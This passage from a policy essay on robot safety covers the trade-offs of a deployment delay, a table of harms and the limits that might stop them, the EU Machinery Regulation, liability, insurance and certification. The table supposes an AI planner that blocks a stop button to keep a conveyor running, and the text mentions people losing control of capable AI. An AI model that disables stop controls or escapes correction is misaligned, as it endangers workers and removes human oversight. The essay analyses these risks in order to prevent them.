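A delay is worth more if engineers use it to run the tens of thousands of varied tests that a low harm rate requires, or to record how fast people's hands really move. Standards committees and governments could also use it to finish their rules. But a six-month delay starting now would end in June 2027. ISO's standard for humanoids that could fall over is not due until about May 2028, and the UN's experts have until late 2028. Six months would be enough to fix a known fault, such as a sensor that misses kneeling people, but not to put most of the planned rules in place.

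Holding back robots also hurts people, because some robots prevent injuries. Mint quotes Wei Ding of Noble Machines, which is developing a humanoid for mines and construction sites, on the danger of working near toxic chemicals and heavy machinery. Ding is selling the robot, but the point is fair. Waymo's robotaxis also injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, so delaying them means more pedestrians get hurt.

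Suppose a new kind of robot would prevent 100 serious injuries a year and cause 20. A six-month delay would spare the 10 people whom the robots would have hurt, but 50 others would get hurt doing the robots' work, a net increase of 40 injuries. If engineers use the six months to reduce the injuries that the robots cause from 20 to 5 a year, the improvement will offset that increase after the robots have been in use for two years and eight months. If engineers would have made the same improvement anyway, by learning from robots in use, the delay may never prevent as many injuries as it added.

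The balance would be different for a robot that causes more injuries than it prevents, or for a harm that nobody could undo. A company can recall a robot that pinches fingers. But if the worst case is that people permanently lose control of very capable AI systems, it would be too late to learn from the first failure, and even a delay with serious drawbacks could be worthwhile.

### Which harms would limits stop?

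Some limits end a hazard, and others only move it to a later date or to another owner.

| Harm | Limit | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| An arm crushes a technician who is clearing a jam | Low force, or cutting and locking out the power | Prevents it while people keep to the limit |
| A household robot serves peanuts to someone with an allergy | Companies sell only narrow robots | Postpones it until somebody sells a general one |
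| A planner blocks a stop button to keep a conveyor running | The factory uses only fixed programs | Prevents it there, but not in other factories |
| Somebody fixes a gun to a delivery robot | Pledges and checks on customers | Makes it somewhat rarer |
| An army sends armed robots into battle | Safety rules for civilian robots | None |

The first row describes the kind of accident that has caused most of the deaths so far, and preventing it needs no agreement between rival companies or countries. A factory that locks out the power protects its own technicians even if no other factory does the same.

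Delaying a recurring harm also reduces the total number of people hurt. If a hazard injures 20 people a year, a six-month delay prevents 10 injuries, even if the hazard then arrives at full strength. Delaying a single catastrophe only changes its date unless people use the extra time to prevent it or limit the damage.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Law can stop a company from dropping a safety measure when a competitor does. The most relevant law for ordinary robots is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Like ISO 12100, it requires manufacturers to make the design safer before relying on guards and warnings.

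The regulation also has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that can change as they learn. Such a machine's control system must not let it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct the machine at any time, and its software must record data on safety decisions and keep them for a year. The regulation also forbids any change to the machine's settings that could create a hazard, whether an operator makes the change or the machine does as it learns.

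This comes close to a legal duty to keep a robot to its job. But the manufacturer defines the job, and the rule doesn't limit how broadly. "Welding this seam" is a defined task, and a manufacturer might argue that "household chores" is one too. It is also unclear whether the rule covers a robot whose AI model stops learning before sale, since the robot's behaviour is general but no longer evolves.

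The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lets manufacturers assess many machines themselves but requires an outside body to assess six categories, two of which concern self-evolving software that performs a safety function. A company avoids that requirement if a learned model plans the work but a fixed, conventional program stops the arm. So the law gives companies a reason to keep the safety filter separate from the AI, which the proofs about robot motion also support.

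The law excludes weapons and machines designed specially for the military or the police. It also excludes many household appliances, probably including robot vacuum cleaners, and lawyers may argue over whether a humanoid robot that vacuums counts as an appliance. The new requirements will not apply to most robots already in use.

A 2026 EU law requires the European Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that are equivalent to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The EU had planned to apply those rules directly to machines, on top of the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* sets a deadline of 2 August 2028 for the new requirements to apply.

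Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the period until then a "two-year limbo". It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to detect a person, with no record that would let anyone find out why. The concern is reasonable, but moving the rules into another law did not cause most of the wait. The European Union also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products to the same date, because the technical standards were late. Workers would be less protected if the Commission missed its deadline or wrote weaker requirements. The rules on defined tasks and safety records still start in January.

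### Liability, insurance and certificates

A company may also keep a limit because removing it would be expensive. Other manufacturers presumably noticed the $10 million verdict in the Robert Williams case. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect in a robot's AI model as well as in its gripper.

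Liability works best when the harm is easy to trace and the company can afford to pay. It is weaker against a small firm that one claim would bankrupt, and it is useless after a catastrophe that no company could pay for. It also has to apply to whoever removed the limit. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that alters a robot in a way that creates a new hazard and requires new guards generally takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A factory owner who wants to double an arm's speed limit would then have to assess the risk again.

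Insurance turns the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly bill. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 million claim. The insurer has to charge at least $2,000 a year. If a safety system cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000, the minimum falls to $200, and a $5,000 system pays for itself in less than three years. The owner then has a reason to leave the system on, if the insurer checks that it is.

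The insurer would first need to know that the rate really was 1 in 10,000. By the same calculation as for clean test runs, that would take about 30,000 robot-years of operation without a claim. The 5,500 or so humanoids that Unitree sold in 2025 would need more than five years to build up that record together, and only if nobody changed their software in the meantime. Insurers can price cover for a welding arm from decades of claims, but for new general robots they will have to guess, require a fence around the robot or refuse cover.

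Updates cause the same problem for certificates. An inspector approves a particular machine with particular software, and the manufacturer may replace the software a month later. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring a machine to identify its safety software on request and to collect evidence of any change to it. Investigators could then find out after an accident whether the owner had raised the speed limit, but someone would have to check the machine to discover the change beforehand.
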